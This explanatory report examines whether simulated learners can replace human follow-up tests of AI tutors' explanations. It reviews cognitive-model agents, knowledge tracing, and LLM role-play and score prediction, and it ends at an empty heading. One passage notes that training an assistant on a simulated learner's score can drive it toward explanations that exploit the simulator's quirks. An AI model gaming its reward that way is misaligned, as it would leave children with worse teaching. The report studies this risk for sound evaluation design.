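# Simulated learners as substitutes for human follow-up tests of AI explanations

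## What the human follow-up test measures and why it is expensive

A simulated learner is a computer program that stands in for a person in a test of teaching. It takes in an explanation and then answers questions on the material. Developers of AI assistants use simulated learners to find out whether an assistant's explanations work, because the same test with people takes weeks of school time and many staff. A simulated learner is useful only so far as it predicts the result of the human test, so this report describes the human test first.

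Suppose a twelve-year-old asks an assistant how to add 1/3 and 1/4. The assistant explains that thirds and quarters both divide into twelfths, so the sum is 4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12. She then solves 1/3 + 1/5 with the explanation still on the screen. This assisted success is weak evidence that she understood why the denominators have to match, because she could have just put new numbers into the same steps. The following week, she gets 2/5 + 1/4 on paper, without the assistant. If she answers 13/20, that is independent success, meaning a correct solution with no help available.

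A follow-up test, which many studies call a post-test, is a test that the learner takes after the explanation and without the assistant's help. Its raw score reflects both what the explanation taught and what she already knew, so some studies also test her beforehand and calculate the learning gain, which is the score after the explanation minus the score before it. Retention is success that lasts through a delay, such as the week in the example. Transfer is success on a problem that needs the same idea but that she cannot solve by copying the steps. For this lesson, "Which is larger, 5/8 or 7/12?" would be a transfer item, because she can solve it with common denominators (15/24 against 14/24) but has no addition to imitate. A student may retain a procedure for months without ever applying it to a new kind of problem.

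Even a solid gain does not show that the explanation helped, since students also improve by practising or by taking the first test. To find out, the tester needs to assign students at random to either the explanation or a comparison group that gets a different explanation or none.

### Practice scores and exam scores

A study at a high school in Turkey showed how badly assisted success can mislead. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed.

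The groups differed only in how they practiced. One group of classes worked from textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, the same window with hidden instructions for the model to give hints but not the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes.

In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, scores run from 0 to 1. Students with textbooks alone averaged 0.28 on the practice problems and 0.32 on the exam. GPT Base raised the practice average by 0.137 (48%) and GPT Tutor raised it by 0.361 (127%). On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 0.054 (17%) below the textbook group, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor were statistically indistinguishable from it. A developer who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both assistants far above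 the textbook.

The likely reason is answer leakage, where the assistant gives away the solution and a correct answer no longer shows learning. The most common message students sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's mistakes might also have caused the harm, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. If so, the harm to exam scores should have been greatest on problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues found a weak pattern of this kind for arithmetic errors but no measurable one for logical errors, which were far more common. They concluded that students had mainly used the assistant as a crutch.

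The students could not have reported the harm themselves either. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

These results are for GPT-4 in 2023, and with later models the harm may differ in size or not occur at all. The exam came minutes after the practice, and each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. It therefore tested whether students could solve problems on their own, but it didn't test retention over time and barely tested transfer to new kinds of problems.

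*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that added the delay. In March 2026, more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice platform, and about a week later they took a short test without it. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an AI tutor that withheld direct answers or only the platform's videos and worked solutions. They also randomized whether the student had to get three questions in a row right before moving on (the "mastery" rule), and which of two topics the student practised. The later test covered both topics, so each student's score on the practised topic could be compared with their score on the unpractised one.

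Among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who reached three right in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference a week later. So students can do better during a session without doing better later, even when no AI is present to leak an answer. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher than the others on the delayed question from the first exercise they had practised, and essentially the same on the matching unpractised question. Real learning would be expected to produce this pattern, but the difference was only marginally significant. Philip Oreopoulos, the lead author, told FutureEd that the study offered "at least some hints" of positive value.

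Small effects are hard to detect in human follow-up tests. A three-point effect was barely detectable with 6,000 students, and the practice itself added only about four points on the same question.

### What one human test takes

The parts of such a trial are easiest to see in a smaller one. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for teaching, on Eedi, an online mathematics platform that British schools use in lessons. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

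The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to receive live tutoring by chat. Within the tutoring group, they then randomised each session so that either a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. Because the same students received both kinds of tutoring, differences between students were unlikely to be mistaken for differences between tutors. However, this also meant the researchers could not measure the effect of a whole term with LearnLM.

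Supervision was the most demanding part of the trial. Seventeen qualified teachers were on hand during class hours on each day of the trial. They read all 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted and approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. They approved 74.4% without changes, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. This precaution makes sense when the learners are children and the assistant is untried, but it means that the trial tested LearnLM together with a teacher rather than LearnLM alone. Some teachers also said in interviews that they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, that reduced the measured difference between the two kinds of tutoring.

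The measured benefit of tutoring also depends on the choice of outcome. Right after the help, the platform showed students the question they had just missed. Of those who had talked to a human tutor, 91.2% got it right, against 93.0% with LearnLM and 65.4% with the written hint. This retry is close to assisted success, since the student has just had help with the same question. A more demanding measure was the first question of the next unit, on a new topic that builds on the last. The rates were 60.7% for human tutors, 66.2% for LearnLM and 56.2% for hints. The advantage of a human tutor over a hint was therefore about 26 points on the retry but only 4.5 points on the new topic.

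The LearnLM Team and Eedi estimate a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM beats human tutors on the next-unit question. The estimated gap is 5.5 points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points, which means the true gap has a 95% probability of falling in that range under their statistical model. Because the interval includes zero, the result from seven weeks in five schools is promising but not conclusive. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times the data.

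This trial was fairly economical because it took its scores from the students' ordinary work on the platform instead of a specially written test. The Turkish trial used some 300 hours of lessons (about fifty classes, four sessions each) and covered around 15% of the semester's mathematics in each grade. It needed laptops for two of its three groups, a staff member beside the teacher in each experimental session, and independent graders. Five class sessions did not receive their assigned treatment, in some cases because the laptops arrived late. The Tennessee experiment took less of each student's time, about 50 minutes of practice and 15 to 20 of testing, but it involved 20 schools, just under 100 teachers and a platform that a team of developers had built for the purpose.

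Other trials run longer. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors. The trial involved 1,000 elementary school students and took place between March and May 2024. LA School Report describes a trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, that covered 18 middle schools over two school years. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that 96% of students with access tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, mostly with bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Even after two years, the trial provided much more evidence about access to a tutor than about the tutor's explanations.

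Small studies avoid most of these burdens but give less precise results. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, compared learning gains among 274 people who received help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors, or no help in one of four areas of mathematics. That makes twelve groups of about 23 people each. Only the ChatGPT help produced significantly larger gains than no help, but the gains from ChatGPT and human tutors did not differ significantly, so a developer would still be unsure which explanations to prefer.

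All these trials also take long enough that the model tested can be outdated by the time the results are published. The version of LearnLM that students used in May 2025 was a tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, but when the report came out, it recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. A team that changes its assistant every few weeks cannot run a school trial for each change.

### How little of this evidence exists

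The expense helps explain why most studies of AI tutors omit the human follow-up test. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) classified 88 studies of tutors built on large language models (LLMs) by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Of these, 76 offered at least some evidence about the quality of the teaching, such as ratings of the tutor's replies, and 27 offered evidence of an effect on what happened next in the task or conversation. Ten measured learning in people, and one measured transfer or delayed retention.

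The only study at the top is the Tennessee experiment. Its delayed questions were new to the students but generally of the same type as the practice questions, so by the definitions above it is evidence of retention, not transfer. The number of studies that measured transfer may well be zero.

Adak and colleagues warn against reading these counts as failure rates, since many of the 88 studies dealt with a single component of a tutor and never claimed to show learning. Of the 34 that reported some consequence for the learner or the task, the same ten measured human learning. More human evidence exists outside the collection, including the Turkish trial and the LearnLM trial. Within it, more studies used a simulated learner (14) than measured learning in people (ten).

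### Replacing the person

A program takes the place of the twelve-year-old and reads the assistant's explanation of how to add 1/3 and 1/4. The explanation is then removed, and the program answers 2/5 + 1/4 or the question about 5/8 and 7/12. The test items, the marking and the comparison between explanations stay the same. Only the week's wait cannot be copied directly, because a program does not forget unless its builder designs it to.

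A simulated learner has one advantage over a child, who can't return to the state they were in before reading an explanation. The tester can reset the simulated learner to its starting state and give it a rival explanation of the same sum, as often as they like.

Developers use the resulting scores in two ways. One is to compare explanations. A team shows the same simulated learners explanations from two versions of an assistant and keeps the version whose readers do better on the follow-up test. The simulated scores can be consistently too high or too low for this purpose, as long as they rank the explanations in the same order as people's scores would.

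The other use is in reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simulated learner's test result can serve as the score. Each explanation the assistant tries then needs a new test result, and no school could supply results that quickly. The simulation must also match children more closely, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever raises the score, including explanations that exploit quirks of the program that children do not share.

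## Simulated learners built from cognitive models

The idea of testing lessons on simulated students predates today's language models by decades. In 1994, VanLehn, Ohlsson and Nason proposed three uses for such programs: teachers could practise tutoring on them, students could learn alongside them as companions, and designers could try out a lesson on them before real students saw it. In *AIED 2013 Simulated Learners Workshop*, McCalla and Champaign found that researchers had worked a great deal on companions but little on testing lessons.

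Kurt VanLehn had already built a program for testing lessons, called Sierra. In *Two pseudo-students* (VanLehn, 1990), Sierra learned subtraction from the examples and exercises in two American textbooks. Children often pick up a faulty procedure, or "bug", that produces the same wrong answer every time, and VanLehn wanted to know how lessons give rise to bugs. He compared the bugs in the 63 procedures that Sierra learned with those of 1,147 children aged 6 to 9 who were learning from textbooks. Sierra reproduced between 52% and 85% of the children's bugs, depending on how he matched them. Because Sierra kept a record of its learning, he could also trace a bug to its cause. Many bugs arose when the learner met a problem it could not yet solve, in an exercise or even in the diagnostic test, and invented a procedure to get past it.

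Sierra took no words as input. VanLehn left out the textbooks' explanations because he judged from earlier research that children who acquire bugs make little use of them. He may have been right about those children, but a program that doesn't process explanations can't test whether an AI assistant's explanation works. The later programs described below have much the same limitation.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

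The simplest model of a learner does not solve problems. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s, takes a student's record of right and wrong answers and estimates the probability that she has mastered a skill. Tutoring software uses the estimate to decide when she has practised enough. The model treats each skill as either known or unknown and usually assumes that students never forget. As Zhang and MacLellan explain in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, it needs four numbers for each skill:

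- the probability that the student knows the skill at the start (initial mastery);
- the probability that she learns it at each practice attempt (the learning rate, t);
- the probability that she answers correctly without knowing it (guess, g);
- the probability that she answers wrongly despite knowing it (slip, s).

Let m be the current probability of mastery. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives a revised probability:

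m′ = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g]

The top line is the chance that she knew the skill and did not slip. The bottom line is the total chance of a correct answer, lucky guesses included. After a wrong answer, the formula is instead:

m′ = ms / [ms + (1 − m)(1 − g)]

In both cases she may also have learned something from the attempt, so the model adds a share of the remaining probability:

new m = m′ + (1 − m′)t

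Suppose the twelve-year-old has a 0.30 probability of knowing how to add fractions with different denominators. Slip is 0.10, guess is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.15. Her predicted chance of getting the next problem right is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41. If she gets it right, mastery rises to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, and the learning step raises it to about 0.71. Her predicted chance of another correct answer is then 0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.20, or about 0.70. If she had answered wrongly, mastery would have fallen to about 0.19 after the learning step. After three correct answers, mastery would be about 0.99, above the usual threshold of 0.95.

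This calculation does not use the text of an explanation. The model's only inputs are the name of the skill and whether the answer was right, so a clear explanation and a confusing one produce the same mastery estimate. A tester could fit a separate learning rate for each explanation, but that would require answers from students who had read it, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The model also cannot generate answers to a follow-up test. It can estimate a 70% chance that the girl will add 2/5 and 1/4 correctly, but it cannot produce the correct answer, 13/20, or the 3/9 that a child gets by adding the tops and the bottoms.

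### Learning rules from examples

SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner, two systems that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, produce answers inside tutoring software that breaks each problem into fields to fill in. They learn from demonstrations of correct steps and from feedback on their own attempts. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) describes three things SimStudent has to work out: how to produce the demonstrated value, where on the screen to find the numbers it needs, and when the resulting rule applies.

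An Apprentice Learner agent (a single simulated student) usually starts a fractions lesson able only to add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers. Given 1/3 + 1/4, it has no rule that fits, so it requests a demonstration, and the tutoring software puts 12 in the first denominator field. The agent then searches for a chain of operations that produces 12 from the numbers on the screen, and finds 3 × 4. It generalises this into a rule that multiplies whatever two denominators appear in those positions.

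The agent still has to learn when to use the rule. In *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (MacLellan, Stowers and Brady, 2023), it receives +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. From these scores it learns to predict how much reward each rule will bring in a given situation. On the next problem it applies the rule with the highest predicted reward, or requests another demonstration if no rule looks worthwhile. After some failures, for example, it might restrict the multiply-the-denominators rule to fractions with a plus sign between them. This learning takes a handful of problems. *TutorGym* (2025), a test bed for simulated students and tutors, contrasts such learners with data-driven methods that need thousands or millions of training experiences.

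The same process produces mistakes, because a single correct example often fits several rules. If the demonstration is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the 4 could come from 2 × 2 or 2 + 2. An agent that learns to add the denominators will give the answer to 1/3 × 1/4 a denominator of 7. An agent can also learn a correct procedure but apply it too widely, for instance by converting fractions to a common denominator before multiplying them.

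A simulated learner can know too much to be a good stand-in for a beginner, because a learner's mistakes depend on what it knew beforehand. Koedinger and colleagues give the example of a student who sees that "subtract 5" is a good next step for 3x + 5 = 7. A student who reads the 5 as a bare number, not as the term +5, may then subtract 2 from both sides of 4x − 2 = 5, as beginners commonly do. When the researchers gave SimStudent only this kind of shallow knowledge, it learned more slowly but predicted students' errors much better. With stronger knowledge of algebra, its errors were almost never the kinds that students commonly made.

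A simulated learner's gaps in knowledge can also differ from those of the people it models. MacLellan, Matsuda and Koedinger acknowledge in *Toward a reflective SimStudent* that such learners sometimes generalise in ways those people never do.

There is some evidence that the rules SimStudent learns resemble students' knowledge. Koedinger and colleagues taught SimStudent algebra, chemistry calculations, fraction addition and the choice between English articles. They used its rules as a list of the skills in each subject and checked how well that list predicted students' improvement with practice. SimStudent's list predicted better than an expert's in every subject except fraction addition. In algebra, SimStudent had learned separate rules for 3x = 12 and −x = 12, where the experts had written one, and real students made many more errors on the second type. However, the gains in accuracy were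 tiny (in algebra, the prediction error fell from 0.4024 to 0.3999). SimStudent's rules also did not indicate which type of equation would be harder, so the researchers got that from the students' data.

Koedinger and colleagues likened testing instruction on a simulated learner to crash-testing a car. They listed several studies that had compared teaching methods this way, including one in which SimStudent learned better from mixed problem types than from one type at a time. They noted that none of those studies had included the ideal check, a randomised experiment to test whether the method that worked better for simulated learners also worked better for students.

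### Two experiments with people

A decade later, MacLellan's *Model Human Learners* (2025) simulated two experiments that other researchers had already run with people. MacLellan used an Apprentice Learner model called Trestle, which started with only basic arithmetic, and did not fit it to any of the students' answers.

Patel, Liu and Koedinger had run the first experiment with a fractions tutor and published it in 2016. MacLellan's data came from 79 students, who each solved 24 addition and 24 multiplication problems. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a blocked or an interleaved order. Students in the blocked order did all the additions with equal denominators, then those with different denominators, then the multiplications, while the interleaved order mixed the three types at random. Everyone then took an eight-problem post-test in the same software, without hints or feedback.

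MacLellan created one agent for each student and gave it the same problems in the same order, through a machine-readable copy of the tutor. The agents also took the post-test. A problem counted as wrong if it involved any mistake or hint request. He dropped students with corrupted records, which left 78 for the practice comparison and 71 for the human post-test.

The students who practised in interleaved order did worse during practice and better on the post-test, and so did the agents. MacLellan reported the differences as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) between groups. During practice, interleaving multiplied the odds by 0.50 for students and 0.40 for agents. On the post-test, it multiplied them by 2.35 for students and 7.75 for agents.

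This result is encouraging for replacing human follow-up tests, because anyone relying on practice scores alone would have picked the wrong order. The students with GPT-4 in Turkey showed a similar reversal, although for a different reason. The agents' reversal may have happened because an agent in a long block of multiplications never meets a problem on which its multiplication rule would be wrong, so it has little chance to learn when not to use it. In mixed practice, an agent can apply a rule too broadly and be corrected while feedback is still available.

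The model was much less accurate about the size of the benefit. MacLellan's regression implies that on post-test additions with different denominators, a typical student would get about 59% right after blocked practice and 77% after interleaved practice. For agents, the figures are about 11% and 48%. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore expect a gain of 37 percentage points, while the estimated gain for students is 18. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.0 to 5.52, so the true benefit could be close to zero or larger than 18 points.

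Most of the mismatch probably comes from what the students already knew. On average, students made errors on 53.8% of first problems, while the agents, which started with no knowledge of fractions, made errors on all of them. MacLellan describes the model as predicting how students would perform if they had arrived with no fraction skills. The differences between problem types were also larger for the agents than for the students. On the post-test, students' odds of success were about 4 times higher for multiplication than for addition with different denominators, while the agents' odds were 38 times higher.

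The second experiment used puzzles meant to make earlier knowledge unhelpful. Lee, Betts and Anderson had recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and published the results in 2015. Each person solved 32 arithmetic puzzles made of boxes and arrows, half of them easy and half hard. In a hard puzzle, the solver had to discover that the number in an empty box should make a second sum correct, as 4 does in 7 − □ = 3. Nobody explained the rule, but solvers were told whether each answer was correct.

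One group received constrained puzzles, in which only the correct procedure gave a whole number. The other group received unconstrained puzzles, in which wrong procedures could also give whole numbers. MacLellan analysed only the hard puzzles because people had mostly solved the easy ones on the first attempt, using knowledge that the agents lacked. People got 19.1% of the constrained puzzles and 8.8% of the unconstrained ones right. The agents got 19.6% and 10% right, respectively.

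These figures are close for a model that had no human data to learn from. Odds ratios calculated directly from the percentages are about 0.41 for people and 0.46 for agents. The reported odds ratios are further apart, at 0.17 and 0.46, but MacLellan's analysis allowed for differences between individual people and not between agents, which all started out identical.

The simulation also led to a new explanation of the result. Lee, Betts and Anderson had suggested that constrained puzzles help because whole numbers are easier to calculate with than fractions. The agents calculate with both equally easily, yet they showed the same benefit. MacLellan instead proposes that constrained puzzles leave fewer wrong rules that fit the right answer. In an unconstrained puzzle whose answer is 4, a solver might think the answer came from 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 when the correct calculation was 7 − 3. The simulation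 shows that easier calculation isn't needed to produce the effect, but it doesn't rule out that it also helps people, who do find fractions harder.

Across the two experiments, the model matched the direction of the human results on three measures: practice and post-test performance for the fractions, and accuracy for the puzzles. Random guessing would match all three one time in eight. MacLellan also knew the human results beforehand. He had used earlier Apprentice Learner models to simulate fraction practice in 2016 and 2017, so the fractions result in particular was not a blind prediction. Neither experiment compared explanations. They varied the order of the problems and the numbers in them, which an agent can take in directly.

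### Fitting a model to one student

A generic agent with no knowledge of fractions is a poor model of a student who has already seen them. MacLellan and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this by fitting an agent to each student. An optimisation program called HyperOpt chooses which fraction skills the agent starts with and settings such as how often it guesses. It runs the agent through the problems the student received, measures how often one gets a step right and the other gets it wrong, and uses the result to choose a better configuration.

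After twenty rounds of this, agents fitted to 24 students matched those students' answers on their first ten problems better than generic agents did. This is weak evidence, because the researchers fitted and tested the agents on the same answers. In a fairer check, they fitted agents to 15 students' answers on the first five problems and predicted their answers on the next 15 problems. The fitted agents again did better than generic ones, although later problems are easier to predict because students make fewer errors on them.

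They then used fitted agents to estimate how a student would have done with a different lesson. For one strong and one weak student, they simulated blocked practice, interleaved practice and a new "faded" order that started in blocks and gradually became interleaved. The order made little difference for the strong student, who already knew most of the material. For the weak student, the predicted error rate fell to about 20% by the third opportunity to use a skill in the faded order, the fifth in the blocked order and the fifteenth in the interleaved order.

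No student had used the faded order, so these predictions could not be compared with human results. They also concern errors during practice, which are a poor guide here. The blocked order in the same tutor had led to fewer practice errors but worse post-test scores. MacLellan and colleagues proposed a human experiment and a final quiz for the agents as future work.

Fitting an agent also requires data from the person it represents. For a new lesson, the tester could use the student's pre-test, which MacLellan and colleagues suggest as a source. A short pre-test would show that a student cannot add 1/3 and 1/4, but it might not show which parts of the procedure she already knows.

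### An inspectable learner with narrow inputs

These learners are useful for follow-up tests mainly because they start with so little knowledge. An agent that starts with only whole-number arithmetic can answer 2/5 + 1/4 only if it learned a method during the lesson, whereas a language model has usually been trained on fraction addition already. If the agent fails, the tester can read its rules and find the faulty one. *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (2026) continues this line of work with a learner that builds candidate procedures from a demonstration in a form that people can inspect.

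A simulated learner can also be useful without matching people's scores. Zhang and MacLellan had 30 agents practise fractions with software that used Bayesian knowledge tracing to decide when to stop. The software stopped some agents after only a few attempts, while their error rates were still high. The cause was a programming error that made the software update its estimates for every skill in a type of problem whenever an agent filled in one field. Summer schools had used this code for two years without anyone noticing the error.

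Zhang and MacLellan also compared the knowledge-tracing parameters estimated from agents with those estimated from real students. Learning rates for the different skills correlated at about 0.65, so students tended to be slow to learn the same skills as the agents. Guess and slip rates showed no notable correlation. Agents may therefore be a better guide to which steps of a lesson need more practice than to how often students will answer carelessly.

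The drawback of an inspectable learner is the work of building it. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) says that traditional cognitive models have had limited reach because experts must write each unit of knowledge as code. Learners that acquire their own rules reduce this labour. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) reports that half of the untrained users of one such system, AI2T, taught it to solve mathematical tasks perfectly with 14 to 21 problems. Someone still has to decide what the learner knows at the start, divide each task into fields and build an interface that a program can read.

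Researchers have applied these learners outside mathematics, for example to chemistry and English grammar, but the tasks still consist of separate steps that software can check. The fractions tutor accepted only one method, multiplying the two denominators, so it would have marked a student wrong for adding 1/4 and 1/6 in twelfths. An agent trained on that tutor would fail the transfer item about 5/8 and 7/12 whatever explanation it received, because it has no rule for comparing fractions and no field for the answer.

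An explanation in ordinary prose is harder to test, because someone must first convert it into demonstrated steps. Suppose one explanation of 1/3 + 1/4 shows why thirds and quarters both divide into twelfths, and another gives only the instruction to multiply the denominators. Both lead to 4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12, so the agent receives the same numbers in the same fields and gets the same score, even if children would learn much more from one of them. SimStudent accepts markers for which numbers to attend to, so a tester could add clues by hand, but the result would then depend partly on how the tester interpreted the explanation.

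## Simulated learners built from language models

A language model can read an explanation written in ordinary prose, which the programs described so far could not, so it would receive the reasons in an explanation of 1/3 + 1/4 as well as the numbers. It can also answer follow-up questions in almost any subject without anyone dividing the task into fields. The drawback is that it could add fractions before it read either explanation.

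Developers deal with this prior knowledge in three main ways. They can tell the model to act as a student, ask it to predict a student's score, or train it further on real students' answers.

### Acting as a student

In a role-play simulation, the developer writes a prompt that describes a student, and the language model answers as that student would. For the twelve-year-old, the prompt might say that she is in seventh grade and can add fractions with equal denominators but not with different ones. The developer then adds the explanation and the test question, and the model answers, usually with some working. The model can also talk with the assistant and make mistakes during the conversation.

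The description can be a skill level from 1 to 5, a list of skills marked as mastered or not, a set of personality traits, or a real student's past answers. Some designs add a memory. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes one called Agent4Edu, which stores a student's past answers, moves recurring facts into longer-term memory, and generates a correction for itself when its behaviour differs from the real student's.

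A prompt gives the model more text to work from, but it does not remove any of the model's knowledge. To answer as the girl would, the model has to work out what she doesn't know and avoid using it at every step. Its training makes this harder. *Embracing Imperfection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically train language models as helpful assistants, which pushes them towards perfect responses.

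He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, showed how quickly a language model can fail to act like a novice. They told GPT-4 that it was an ignorant student watching a Khan Academy video on systems of equations, and that a new skill usually takes 5 to 10 practices to learn. After every few sentences of the transcript, they gave it a quiz of 14 word problems. After six sentences, GPT-4 solved about 40% of them. The first three sentences only introduce a problem, so a real novice could hardly have learned the method by then.

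In their early trials, He-Yueya and colleagues also found that a model might answer like a believable fifth-grader before a lesson and then answer perfectly after reading some teaching material. This is a serious problem for a follow-up test because a useless explanation might produce nearly as large a learning gain as a good one. The cause is re-solving, where the simulated learner corrects its answer using the model's own knowledge instead of the explanation. A tester needs separate checks to detect it.

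Newer models have the same difficulty. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 377 multiple-choice algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, as five different students. The students ranged from a near-expert to a struggling student with "low mastery of most algebra concepts". Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 100% right as the near-expert and 96.8% as the struggling student. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 99.2% and 99.7% whichever student the prompt described.

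More elaborate prompts helped little. A prompt with a numbered skill level lowered the struggling student's score to 89.7%. When An and colleagues told the model to reason step by step, it scored 100% for every profile. When they listed the skills a student had and had not learned, the model made almost no more errors on the unlearned skills than on the learned ones. These were small, inexpensive models. A stronger model might follow a profile more closely, but it would also have more knowledge to suppress.

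A developer could lower the scores by telling the model to make more mistakes, but the average can look believable even when the model misses different questions from the ones real students miss. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) warns that worse performance is not enough to show that a simulation is faithful. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *StudentSim* that a model imitating a student's weaknesses sometimes goes too far and misses problems the real student would solve. They also cite research in which teachers found role-played students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

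Role-play needs no student data, so it's the quickest method to set up. It is useful for rehearsing conversations, such as checking whether an assistant gives away the answer when a student keeps asking for it. Its follow-up scores are much less useful when the model already knows the material, as it does for most school subjects.

### Predicting the score

He-Yueya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to predict how a student would do on a test, which experienced teachers can often do for a class even though they know all the answers themselves. The prompt describes an eighth-grade student and rates, from 1 to 5, the student's skill at setting up systems of equations from a word problem and at solving them. It then shows the worksheet the student has studied and one test question. The model explains its reasoning and gives a probability from 0 to 100 that the student will solve the question.

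The researchers repeat the request for each remaining question in the same conversation, then average the resulting probabilities to predict the post-test score. To predict the pre-test score, they ask the same questions without the worksheet. The difference between the two scores is the predicted learning gain, which a practice effect can't inflate because nobody has taken the test twice.

In one test question, Alyssa is twelve years older than her sister Bethany, and their ages add up to 44. A model playing a student has to give Alyssa's age, either the correct 28 or a believable wrong answer. A model predicting performance only has to give a figure such as 70%, so it can use its knowledge of algebra to judge how hard the question is. But the tester learns less from a prediction, because it includes no wrong answer to examine.

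He-Yueya and colleagues tested whether the predictions agreed with research on people by simulating two published experiments. They first created 120 student descriptions, or personas, with randomly chosen skill levels.

One experiment concerned the expertise reversal effect, the finding that detailed guidance helps beginners but can become useless or harmful as they gain skill. Kalyuga and Sweller had tested it in 2004 with 42 girls at a Sydney school. Some solved eight geometry problems unaided, while others received worked solutions to four of them. The worked solutions helped the less knowledgeable students and made no significant difference to the rest. GPT-3.5 predicted the same pattern for algebra word problems.

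The other was the variability effect, which Paas and Van Merriënboer had tested in 1994 with 60 students at a technical school. Students who studied worked solutions did better on the post-test when the problems were varied than when they were similar, but students who solved the problems themselves did not. The usual explanation is that solving problems already takes up most of a learner's working memory. GPT-3.5 reproduced this pattern too.

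These simulations used 120 personas but at most 25 distinct students, because the personas differed only in two ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers also set GPT-3.5 to give its most consistent output, so two identical personas with the same worksheet should receive nearly the same score. Statistical significance calculated from 120 such scores is not comparable to significance from 120 people.

GPT-3.5's training data also probably included descriptions of experiments on both effects, as He-Yueya and colleagues accept. The prompts never mentioned the effects, though, and the worksheets were new and covered algebra instead of geometry, so GPT-3.5 could not have simply recalled a result for them. But it could have learned the general rule that beginners benefit from worked examples, and given higher scores to beginners whose worksheets contained solutions.

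How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to compare. A model that applies published findings correctly is useful when two explanations differ in a way researchers have studied, but the two replications give little reason to trust its choice when nobody has studied the difference. A better test would use an experiment whose results were published after the model's training ended. The cognitive-model agents in MacLellan's simulations could not have drawn on reports of the experiments they reproduced, although MacLellan had read about them.

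He-Yueya and colleagues also compared the predictions with teachers' opinions. GPT-4 wrote a series of worksheets for a student with low skills, using GPT-3.5's predicted scores to improve them. The researchers then showed pairs of worksheets to 95 people with a teaching background, asked which would help the student more, and kept the answers of the 56 who passed an attention check. Across ten worksheets, the predicted scores and the teachers' preferences correlated at 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

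The correlation is fairly strong, but it is based on only ten worksheets. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91 by the standard approximation. The teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets with predicted scores between 60 and 90, the range that matters most to a developer choosing between two decent explanations. GPT-3.5's scores may reflect real differences that the teachers missed, or the differences may not have existed. Only students' test results could settle this, and no students used the worksheets.

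This early result covers only two effects in one subject, with a model that is now several generations old. The more recent experiment by An and colleagues supports the basic idea but suggests that prediction only partly solves the problem. They gave Gemini the same list of skills but asked it to predict the student's answers as a teacher would, instead of answering as the student. The struggling student's score fell from 96.8% to 86.5% and the average student's from 99.7% to 89.4%, but both were still implausibly high. However, they had simplified the prompt, which came from earlier work by Lu and Wang and originally included worked examples for each skill.

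Prediction is a reasonable way to discard the worst of many drafts of a written explanation. He-Yueya and colleagues recommend it only as a coarse first evaluation before studies with people. It is less suitable for testing a tutoring conversation, because nobody plays the student.

### Training on student records

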